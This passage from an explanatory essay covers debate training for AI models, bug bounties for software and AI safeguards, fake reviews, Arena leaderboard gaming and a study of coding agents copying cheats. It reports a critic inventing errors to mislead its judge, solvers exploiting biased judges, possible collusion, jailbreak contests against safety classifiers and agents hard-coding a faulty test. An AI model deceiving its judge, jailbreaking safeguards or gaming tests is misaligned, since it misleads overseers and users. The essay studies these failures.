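Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training would override bad instructions. They told the solver to hide a subtle error in each solution so that the final answer would be wrong but convincing. At first the solver followed the instruction, but sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it.

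After more training, the solver ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Its accuracy peaked about as high as with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a correct solution wins votes more easily than a disguised mistake.

A solver without a critic also abandoned the instruction, so this recovery did not depend on the critic. The critic kept the judge reliable afterwards. With the handicapped judge, the solver without a critic first learned to give correct answers and then to exploit the judge, while the solver with a critic did not deteriorate in this way.

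In one version with the handicapped judge, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. Unlike the solver, the critic kept misleading the judge throughout training, by inventing arithmetic errors in correct solutions. The reward probably explains the difference. A critic loses votes by defending a wrong solution, so training discourages this, but it gains votes by discrediting a correct one. The solver's accuracy still peaked at about the same level as with an ordinary critic, although the judge was less reliable.

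Kenton and colleagues describe these tests as mild. Training can easily override an instruction to mislead, but a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to change.

### When the critic exploits the judge

All the successful runs limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary experiments without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed.

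Kenton and colleagues therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward if it wrote more. The critic could still reason privately at any length. The limits prevented the collapse, but at 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, training with current models produces a critic that exploits the judge by default.

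A short word limit also keeps out some honest criticism. A subtle mistake in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and a judge who hears only the short version may not be convinced. Limits on trade sizes in a market involve the same compromise.

Part of the critic's advantage comes from speaking second. It can read the solution and choose its best attack, while the solver has to prepare for every attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some value in this because it forces the solver to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution, but they do not find the critic's behaviour reassuring.

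#### Changes that removed the benefit

Small changes to the design made the critic useless. In preliminary tests, when the critic did not learn during training or the rules allowed draws, the solver did no better than it did without an opponent, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

Two attempts to help the judge without a critic also failed. In one, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. In the other, the solver had to write in short numbered steps, which might have made mistakes easier to spot. The solver's accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

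#### Knowing the truth without being able to prove it

The critic stopped improving after about the first quarter of training. When Kenton and colleagues matched the same solver with critics from slightly earlier or later in training, the later critics did better only up to that point.

To find out why, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic separately, using the correct answers. The critic learned fairly well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. It could evidently learn to recognise errors, so the harder part was persuading the judge of them. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too random to learn from or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

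The rules may have added to the difficulty. In the earlier example about prime numbers, a single false step was enough to decide the debate. Here the judge had to rule on the final answer, which can be correct even when the argument for it is faulty. A judge who accepted the critic's objection might still have had to solve the problem to know who had won.

### Does the critic need to be good?

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

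A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. For example, a judge might at first accept 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, then only 30% and 10% once the critic becomes more persuasive. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it is still three times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. If the two rates became equal, training would no longer favor them.

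Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues trained a model that could already solve most of the problems they gave it, so they limited how much it could reason, which may have made the experiment less realistic. Their critic could also write far more than 150 words. Neither explanation shows that judge exploitation has been solved, and Carro and colleagues still call preventing it an open challenge.

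Gould and colleagues (2026), in work for the research group Arcadia Alignment, asked whether improving the critic is worthwhile. They imitated the effect of training without training any models. They generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. For example, the most damaging of ten critiques stands in for what a critic would write once it had learned to win.

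The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. When the judge saw no critique, selecting the solutions it rated highest could lower accuracy. An ordinary critique reduced this loss in programming and proofs. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead made almost no further difference to accuracy in any of the three areas.

Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive because the sample was too small to reveal a modest gain. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, typically because they contained a worked example on which the program would fail. On one problem, no critique contained such an example, and choosing the most persuasive critique lowered accuracy. A follow-up posted under the article found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique usually added little.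 If that holds more widely, much of the benefit comes from using more critiques rather than from a more adversarial critic.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that a critic has to keep learning. The reason may be that selection treats each problem separately, whereas a solver in training can learn a trick on one problem and use it on the rest. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that such tricks spread easily. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver that learned from correct answers did noticeably worse on new ones, but the solver that learned to please the judge lost less of its reward. A judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic would also have fixed weaknesses, which a solver could learn to exploit over a long training run. Nobody has yet compared fixed and learning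 critics in enough full training runs to settle the question.

### Tasks without an answer key

Developers who have the correct answers can train on them directly and don't need a judge. Debate would be most useful for tasks without such answers, such as summarising long documents, writing code that is easy to maintain, or open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues do not know whether their results would carry over to these tasks. A judge can test a mathematical objection by redoing the calculation, but has no comparable way to test the claim that a summary gives the wrong impression. Persuasive nonsense may be harder to detect there.

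It would also be harder to notice that training had gone wrong. Kenton and colleagues knew which solutions were correct, so they could see that unlimited critiques were ruining the solver and that word limits prevented this. Without the answers, they would have seen only that the critic was winning, which could equally mean that it was finding real mistakes. A word limit that works for competition problems might be too short for a critique of a research report, or still long enough for the critic to mislead the judge.

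Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model as a substitute for the truth. Smaller models would act as solver, critic and judge during training, and the larger model would only check the results. This could reveal weaknesses that the smaller judge has and the larger model lacks, but not those they share. A company training its most capable model could not use this method, because there would be no stronger model to check the results.

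Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models with shared bad aims could collude to fool the judge. They propose starting with models that do not yet collude and relying on their opposing rewards to keep them from learning to do so.

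## Bounties for finding faults in software and AI safeguards

A bug bounty pays outsiders to break into a system and report how they did it. The owner publishes rules on what people may attack and how much it will pay for each kind of fault. The finder reports a fault privately, usually with a demonstration, and the owner's staff try to reproduce the fault. If they succeed, the owner pays the finder and repairs it. Many companies run their bounties through HackerOne, a platform that handles the reports and payments.

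The judgment here is the owner's claim that the system is safe. An attack makes that claim more accurate only if the finder reports the fault, the owner confirms it and someone repairs it.

A searcher does much the same job as the critic in the debate experiments, but one who can open a locked account doesn't have to rely on argument to convince the judge. The owner also pays searchers for faults whether or not criminals are attacking.

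### Why searchers leave old programmes

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid by February 2016. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch. The rate of discovery then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By this formula, a programme would receive a quarter as many valid reports in its 32nd week as in its first.

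Programmes with twice as many researchers found slightly more than twice as many faults, but each researcher soon ran out of faults they could find. Ten finds in one programme paid about 25 times as much in total as a single find, but were about 70 times rarer. The chance of another find fell much more slowly for researchers who worked on several programmes. Maillart and colleagues suggest that researchers have different mixes of skills and each quickly finds the faults that suit theirs. They therefore advise programme owners to recruit new researchers rather than try to keep those who have already done well. Their figures don't prove that recruiting would help, though, because software with many faults also attracts more researchers.

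New programmes drew people away from old ones. For each programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports. Programmes with higher rewards received more reports, but an owner may gain little by raising rewards if the current searchers have run out of ideas.

A lack of new reports to a bounty programme is therefore hard to interpret. Few faults may be left, or the searchers may have moved to a newer programme where faults are easier to find.

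### Anthropic's tests of its safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used bounties to test its defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. These defences, called constitutional classifiers, are AI models that read users' messages and Claude's replies and block those that break a written set of rules. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a subject, so it could help someone without expertise through all the steps of making a weapon.

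*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test. Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got answered. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, though the figure could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400.

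None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, the most successful participant had six answers across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work.

The safeguards in this test were too strict for practical use because they refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Many of the best reports also exploited weaknesses in the scoring more than in the safeguards, so Anthropic was partly paying for faults in its own test. One report looked like a universal jailbreak but depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers. The discovery was still useful because the same mistake in a public product would have weakened its safeguards.

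Anthropic then developed a version with a refusal rate only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of Claude without classifiers. In February 2025, it invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The table compares the results, reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), with those of the earlier bounty.

| | Invited bounty | Public test |
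|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| People who got answers to every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The four successful attempts to get through all eight questions came in the last two days of the seven-day test. The public test may have produced a universal jailbreak because of looser safeguards, different questions or a larger crowd. Participants also learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to try the instructions to find out.

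Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so participants could keep working on the same target. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and fix weaknesses it learned of. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of safeguards. It includes classifiers that evaluate a reply together with the conversation that led to it, and probes, which are small detectors that look for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. HackerOne's searchers and several outside institutes, including the British and American government bodies that test AI, attacked versions of this system too. With so many changes, it is hard to tell how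 much of any improvement came from the faults that searchers had reported.

### Competitions and bounties for AI agents

Some AI systems act as agents that can send messages, look up records or make purchases for a user, so a jailbroken agent can do harm directly as well as give harmful advice. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition with cash prizes to find such failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and that more than 60,000 of those attempts made an agent break its rules.

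About 3% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, 50 attempts would have about an 80% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and some agents were easier to break than others, but a low success rate per attempt doesn't make an agent safe.

Gray Swan added successful attacks to a set of tests for other models, so that one discovery could help several developers. The tests improve safety only if developers use them to find and fix the underlying weaknesses, because a model that has learned to resist only those attacks may still fail against new ones.

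In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its competition site with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). OpenAI has a private bounty of up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against biological misuse, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026). OpenAI chooses the participants from those who apply.

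OpenAI also raised the rewards in its ordinary security programme in November 2026, to a maximum of $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) reports that a critical fault in a main product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. It also describes temporary campaigns that pay more for faults in new features, much as Maillart and colleagues recommend. A loyalty scheme rewards people who keep reporting, although Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that newcomers would be more valuable.

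### What a failed search shows

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its system has a serious fault, and that a search would find such a fault 80% of the time. Out of 100 such systems, 50 would have a fault, and the search would find 40 of those faults. It would find nothing in the other 60 systems, 10 of which would have a fault. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 10/60, or about 16.7%.

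This assumes that searchers report everything they find. If p is the initial probability of a fault, d the chance of finding it and r the chance that the finder reports it, the probability after no reports is p(1 − dr)/(1 − pdr). With p at 50%, weak effort or withheld findings make a large difference:

| Chance of finding the fault | Chance that the finder reports it | Probability of a fault after no reports |
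|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 41.2% |
| 30% | 50% | 45.9% |

The company will rarely know how good the search was. If it thinks the search was equally likely to have had an 80% or a 10% chance of finding an existing fault, and assumes that searchers report every fault they find, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault only from 50% to 35.5%. That result also raises the probability that the search was weak from 50% to 61%, because a weak search is more likely to find nothing. The company could test the search by planting known faults and counting how many the searchers find, but this works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

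Repeating the search helps if the second group can find what the first one missed. If a second, independent search with the same 80% chance of finding a fault also found nothing, the probability that one exists would fall from 16.7% to 3.8%. If the second group has the same blind spots, the probability stays at 16.7%.

Searches of curl in August 2026 show how different those blind spots can be. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. On 24 August, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that AI scanners from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more. The security company Aisle then ran its own AI scanner and sent 29 reports. Within days, curl's team had confirmed six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026) by Fort, who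 works for Aisle. But curl's maintainers decided which reports were valid, and Stenberg had published the other scanners' results beforehand.

The length of a search matters too. If Anthropic's public test had lasted five days instead of seven, nobody would have got past all eight questions. Anthropic would have reported that the search had failed, even though the system was vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

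### Faults that finders keep or create

Criminals and spies may offer a finder more than the owner does for a fault the owner doesn't know about, because they can use it until somebody else finds and repairs it. Maillart and colleagues suggest that owners make reporting quick and payment predictable, so that fewer people turn to the black market. Most searchers would probably refuse to sell to criminals at any price, but an owner cannot count on all of them to refuse.

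The most dangerous faults are likely to fetch the highest price elsewhere, so finders have the most reason to withhold them. An owner who receives many reports of minor faults and none of serious ones therefore can't assume that finders would have reported serious ones as readily. *Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (2021) considers a programme that would buy all vulnerabilities. One benefit would be to deplete existing stockpiles, since a hoarded fault becomes much less useful once someone else sells it to the programme and the owner repairs it.

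Finders may also delay reporting a fault to get a higher reward from the owner. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposed bounty that rises steadily until someone claims it, to compensate for the growing difficulty of finding faults. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and rises by $100 a week. A finder who waits a week gains $100 if nobody else reports the fault and loses $1,000 if somebody does. On average, waiting earns more if the chance that somebody else reports it that week is below about 9%, but the fault stays unfixed in the meantime.

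OpenAI has reduced the temptation to hold back a report in the hope of a higher reward, though only a little. When it raised its rewards, it also paid the difference to people who had reported faults in the previous 30 days, according to Schock. Searchers who expect such payments have less reason to wait.

A bounty can reward people for creating faults. A contributor to a program could hide a flaw in its code and have a friend report it. The report would be accurate and the repair would work, but the owner would have paid to fix a flaw that existed only because of the bounty. The risk grows with the reward and with the number of people who can change the code. As with contracts whose settlement traders can influence, people can profit by causing the event that triggers the payment.

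#### When the public cannot see the reports

Secrecy creates a different problem, because the owner may learn of a fault without the public finding out. If a company announces only the searches that find nothing, outsiders who hear no bad news cannot tell whether a search failed to find a fault or found one that the company has not repaired. Private programmes also have fewer searchers, and Maillart and colleagues note that selecting them is expensive.

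After the curl project stopped paying for reports, it still wanted to publish every report, including the incorrect ones, once it had dealt with them (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). Publishing a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon would be dangerous, so an AI company could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and how many succeeded, as Anthropic did, and let an independent body read the reports.

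### How false reports ended curl's bounty

A report with an invented fault takes its sender almost no effort if an AI model writes it, but someone has to read it. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and one in 100 careless reports happens to be right. Each report then earns its sender $10 on average. If the maintainers spend an hour on each report, they work 100 hours to find one fault.

A bond would make careless reports unprofitable. If everyone had to deposit $20 and lost it when a report was wrong, a careless sender would lose almost $10 per report on average, while a careful sender who is right half the time would still gain $490. But a bond would also deter volunteers who are unsure whether they have found a vulnerability.

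Curl tried other remedies before closing its bounty at the end of January 2026. Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but most soon stopped admitting it, LWN reported. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

#### Better reports, and more of them

The number of reports fell sharply at first. The loss of the reward was one possible reason, and another was that curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-sharing site GitHub. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports, and the invented reports did not come back.

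By April, curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share it confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, the level before the flood of AI reports (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. Developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. The improvement is therefore more likely due to better AI tools than to the end of curl's bounty, though removing the reward may have discouraged careless senders.

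People evidently kept searching for vulnerabilities without a reward from curl. Aisle's engineers alone found 35 vulnerabilities that curl had published by October, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). A company that sells a scanner can use these finds as advertising, and others may want the public credit. A less famous program might not attract as much unpaid searching.

Accurate reports proved harder to handle than false ones. In one week in October, curl received about ten reports a day, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he explained that the project could not dismiss reports just because they came from AI, since they were usually correct and ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed.

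Many of these reports describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

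The wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The other figures depend partly on curl's standards, which the project had recently raised so that unlikely problems would count as ordinary bugs. An overloaded judge may have good reasons to become stricter, but the share of confirmed reports can then fall without the reports getting worse. Reporters can appeal to have a real vulnerability officially recorded, so curl cannot dismiss whatever it likes.

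#### Repairing what searchers find

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks after the scanner's message. Some of the AI-suggested fixes that came with the reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix.

An AI-written repair can also give false reassurance. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models seldom blocked every known exploit without breaking something else. Some repairs passed the tests but left the cause of the vulnerability in place. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about simple bugs, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that an owner should test a repair as carefully as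 the original program.

Searchers already do some of this work for curl. When the project announces repairs, many use AI to look for omissions and similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. In October, the maintainers decided to handle all vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, partly so that people could check the repairs before release (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). They accept that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these vulnerabilities, and still keep the most serious faults private until a repair is ready.

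## Ratings and reviews, where others may copy a distortion

A review site cannot pay raters for being right, because no event will show that a restaurant deserved 3.8 stars instead of 4.3. Nor can raters earn the kind of public credit that unpaid researchers get for finding vulnerabilities in curl, where the maintainers rule on whether each report is right. Most of the benefit of an honest vote goes to later readers, not to the person who noticed that the restaurant had too many stars.

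An average is also slow to correct. In the earlier example, 20 fake five-star reviews raised a product's average from 4.0 to 4.17. If the next 100 buyers give it the four stars they think it deserves, the average is still 4.09. A trader can keep selling until the price is right, but a rater has only one vote and can gain more influence only by exaggerating. Seven one-star reviews, for example, would bring the average back to 4.0.

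### False votes on a news site

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how people respond to a false rating when nobody pays them to correct it. The experiment ran for five months on a Reddit-like news site where users vote comments up or down. It covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave each comment a false up-vote, a false down-vote or neither.

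| False first vote | How later viewers responded | Final score, compared with comments left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Up | The next viewer was 32% more likely to vote up, and no more likely to vote down | 25% higher |
| Down | More likely to vote down, but even more likely to vote up | About the same |

A false up-vote also made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the average score was 1.9. The site did not sort comments by popularity, so these comments did not gain readers by moving up the page. The effect could be larger on sites that do.

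The comments that received no false vote show what scores would have been without an attack. Most studies of real markets lack this comparison. Scores were robust to false down-votes, but false up-votes distorted them, since a random vote contains no information about a comment's quality.

Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people copied the false down-votes while others voted against them, and the two effects cancelled out. They might not have if fewer people had voted against the false down-votes or more had copied them. Copying also slows the recovery of market prices, but there a trader who resists it can make a profit.

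#### Friends as correctors

Users of the site could say whether they liked or disliked one another. Friends of a comment's author tended to correct a false down-vote, but enemies did not bother to undo a false up-vote, according to an account of the study on the Brazilian site Observatório da Imprensa.

People will therefore correct some errors without pay. When a comment gets a false down-vote, the commenter's friends may enjoy coming to the rescue. But they would probably have defended a bad comment that deserved its down-vote too, so loyalty is a poor substitute for a profit that people earn only by correcting a wrong score. Loyalty also gives little protection against sellers, who usually want to push their own ratings up, because a false up-vote slightly misleads everyone but wrongs nobody in particular.

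Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry might instead come from a general tendency to vote positively on this site. Aral (2014) reports that both kinds of false vote led more people to vote. If most votes are positive, extra attention alone would help a comment recover from a false down-vote. But the researchers also found that the false votes changed people's opinions.

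The researchers detected the copying in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". They did not establish why it varied by topic.

Deleting a false vote does not remove the later votes it attracted. A site can prevent some copying by hiding scores at first, as Reddit has let its moderators do since 2013. But friends who cannot see a false down-vote have no reason to correct it. A site could also give more weight to ratings on which people with different viewpoints agree, as Community Notes does on X.

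### Fake reviews on Amazon

Readers lose little if a comment's score is too high, but people who buy a bad product because of its reviews lose money. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) is a study of about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers in Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product on Amazon and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the price. For about 15% of the products, the seller also offered a payment, averaging $6.24. Because the recruits had bought the product, Amazon could label their reviews as verified purchases.

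After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating of new reviews rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Many sellers had cut prices or advertised more at the same time, so fake reviews may not have caused all of this increase.

In March 2020, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews, which helped to separate the causes. The 74 products whose sellers began recruiting around that time had no clear increase in reviews, and their sales ranks worsened by about 22%. The ranks of products whose sellers recruited at other times improved by about 16%.

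#### What happened when the fake reviews stopped

When sellers stopped recruiting, ratings and sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings two months after it ended were one-star.

Part of this change is arithmetic. Suppose a product gets ten reviews a week, including four fakes and one honest one-star review. When the fakes stop, the one-star share rises from 10% to 17%, even if no more buyers are disappointed than before. But He and colleagues found that average ratings ended up lower than before the campaign, which the loss of the fakes would not explain. However, earlier campaigns that the researchers did not see might have inflated the starting ratings.

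The low ratings suggest that buyers had been misled, and that mostly low-quality products use fake reviews. This counts against the theory that fake praise can make ratings more informative, which requires better firms to buy more of it. The costs of fake reviews also favour worse products. Suppose two products sell for $25, and the better one costs $20 to make while the other costs $15. By the method that He and colleagues use, including Amazon's commission and other fees, the figures are:

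| Production cost | Cost of one fake review | Profit on an extra sale | Extra sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $19 | $8 | 2.4 |
| $20 | $24 | $3 | 8.1 |

This calculation leaves out repeat customers, who would give the seller of the better product more reason to attract a first purchase.

The one-star reviews pushed ratings back down, but only after people had bought the product. In a prediction market, a trader who corrects a manipulated price can profit from the manipulator's losses. On Amazon, deceived buyers bore the loss themselves and weren't paid for their reviews, which benefited later shoppers. The products kept most of their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months.

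A lower rating after an attack is also not necessarily more accurate. He and colleagues note that some buyers may have left low ratings to pull an inflated average back down. If enough people exaggerate like this, the average could end up too low.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. The deletions seemed well targeted. But on average they came more than 100 days after the reviews were posted, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. Amazon has mixed incentives, because fake reviews damage trust in its ratings but also increase the sales on which it earns commission.

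### Public rankings of AI models

Voters on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, do not know which two models they are comparing, so they cannot simply copy the ranking. They also cannot vote against a model because they notice it ranks too high. The site relies instead on a steady supply of new votes.

Arena's scores account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and a model with an 11-point lead should win about 52%.

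In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that companies could distort these scores by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the highest of several scores can help a company even when the versions are identical. When Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that a gap of this size was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but a company that picks its highest score benefits from that noise. If each score has a typical error of ten points, the best of 27 identical versions will be about 20 points too high on average. If more votes reduce the typical error to five points, the excess falls to about ten.

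Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much larger gains, although they report about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Arena also pointed out that new votes remove this advantage. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and a score that is 11 points too high, 3,000 new votes will halve the error and 30,000 will reduce it to about one point, even if nobody notices the error or is rewarded for correcting it.

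#### Models that suit the voters

New votes do not help if a company has tailored a model to the voters' tastes, because new voters will like it too. In April 2025, Arena ranked a version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised to appeal to human raters. Arena said in a statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

Companies can also learn those tastes from the questions users ask on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 30%. In an experiment, training on data from the site raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training did little for other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how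 much a model would gain with human voters.

#### The rules in 2026

By October 2026, Arena had adopted some of the recommendations, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Only the company receives the results of anonymous tests |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several versions if Arena has the capacity |
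| List all the models that Arena removes | A public list records models retired from comparisons |

If Arena tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the model's release. If a company publishes a score before release, it must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules reduce the advantage of a lucky score and make it harder to substitute a different model, but a company can still try many versions and release the one that voters like best.

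Rigged votes can also change a model's rank, as in the simulations mentioned earlier. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its competitors. Rivals have more reason than ordinary voters to look for errors in a ranking, though mostly for errors that disadvantage them.

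### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

People who copy a false rating usually don't know that it is false, but AI agents can copy an attack even when their instructions forbid it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Honest agents could submit code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty. Others cheated by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

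Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check usually marked a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests, even if it passed by cheating. The table combines results from several experiments that gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna slightly different instructions.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
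| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that the record simply labelled as rejected. One reason may be that even a rejected cheat shows agents how to pass a test that every correct program fails.

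Agents also seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example. Only four of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such message cheated.

Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

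#### Warnings from honest agents

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not show whether the system had accepted its work. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads may depend heavily on the task.

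Warnings worked much better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when it marked it as accepted. A second warning also helped. In an experiment with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after a second.

The experiments did not reward agents for exposing a teammate's cheat, so they do not show whether a reward would have led to more correction. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

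Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that agents cannot see. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, though Vaid did not test this. Deletion would have to be quick, because seeing a cheat can influence agents even after they move on to a different record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record the first time.

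## Community Notes on X

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X (formerly Twitter), gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, whereas an average counts every vote equally.

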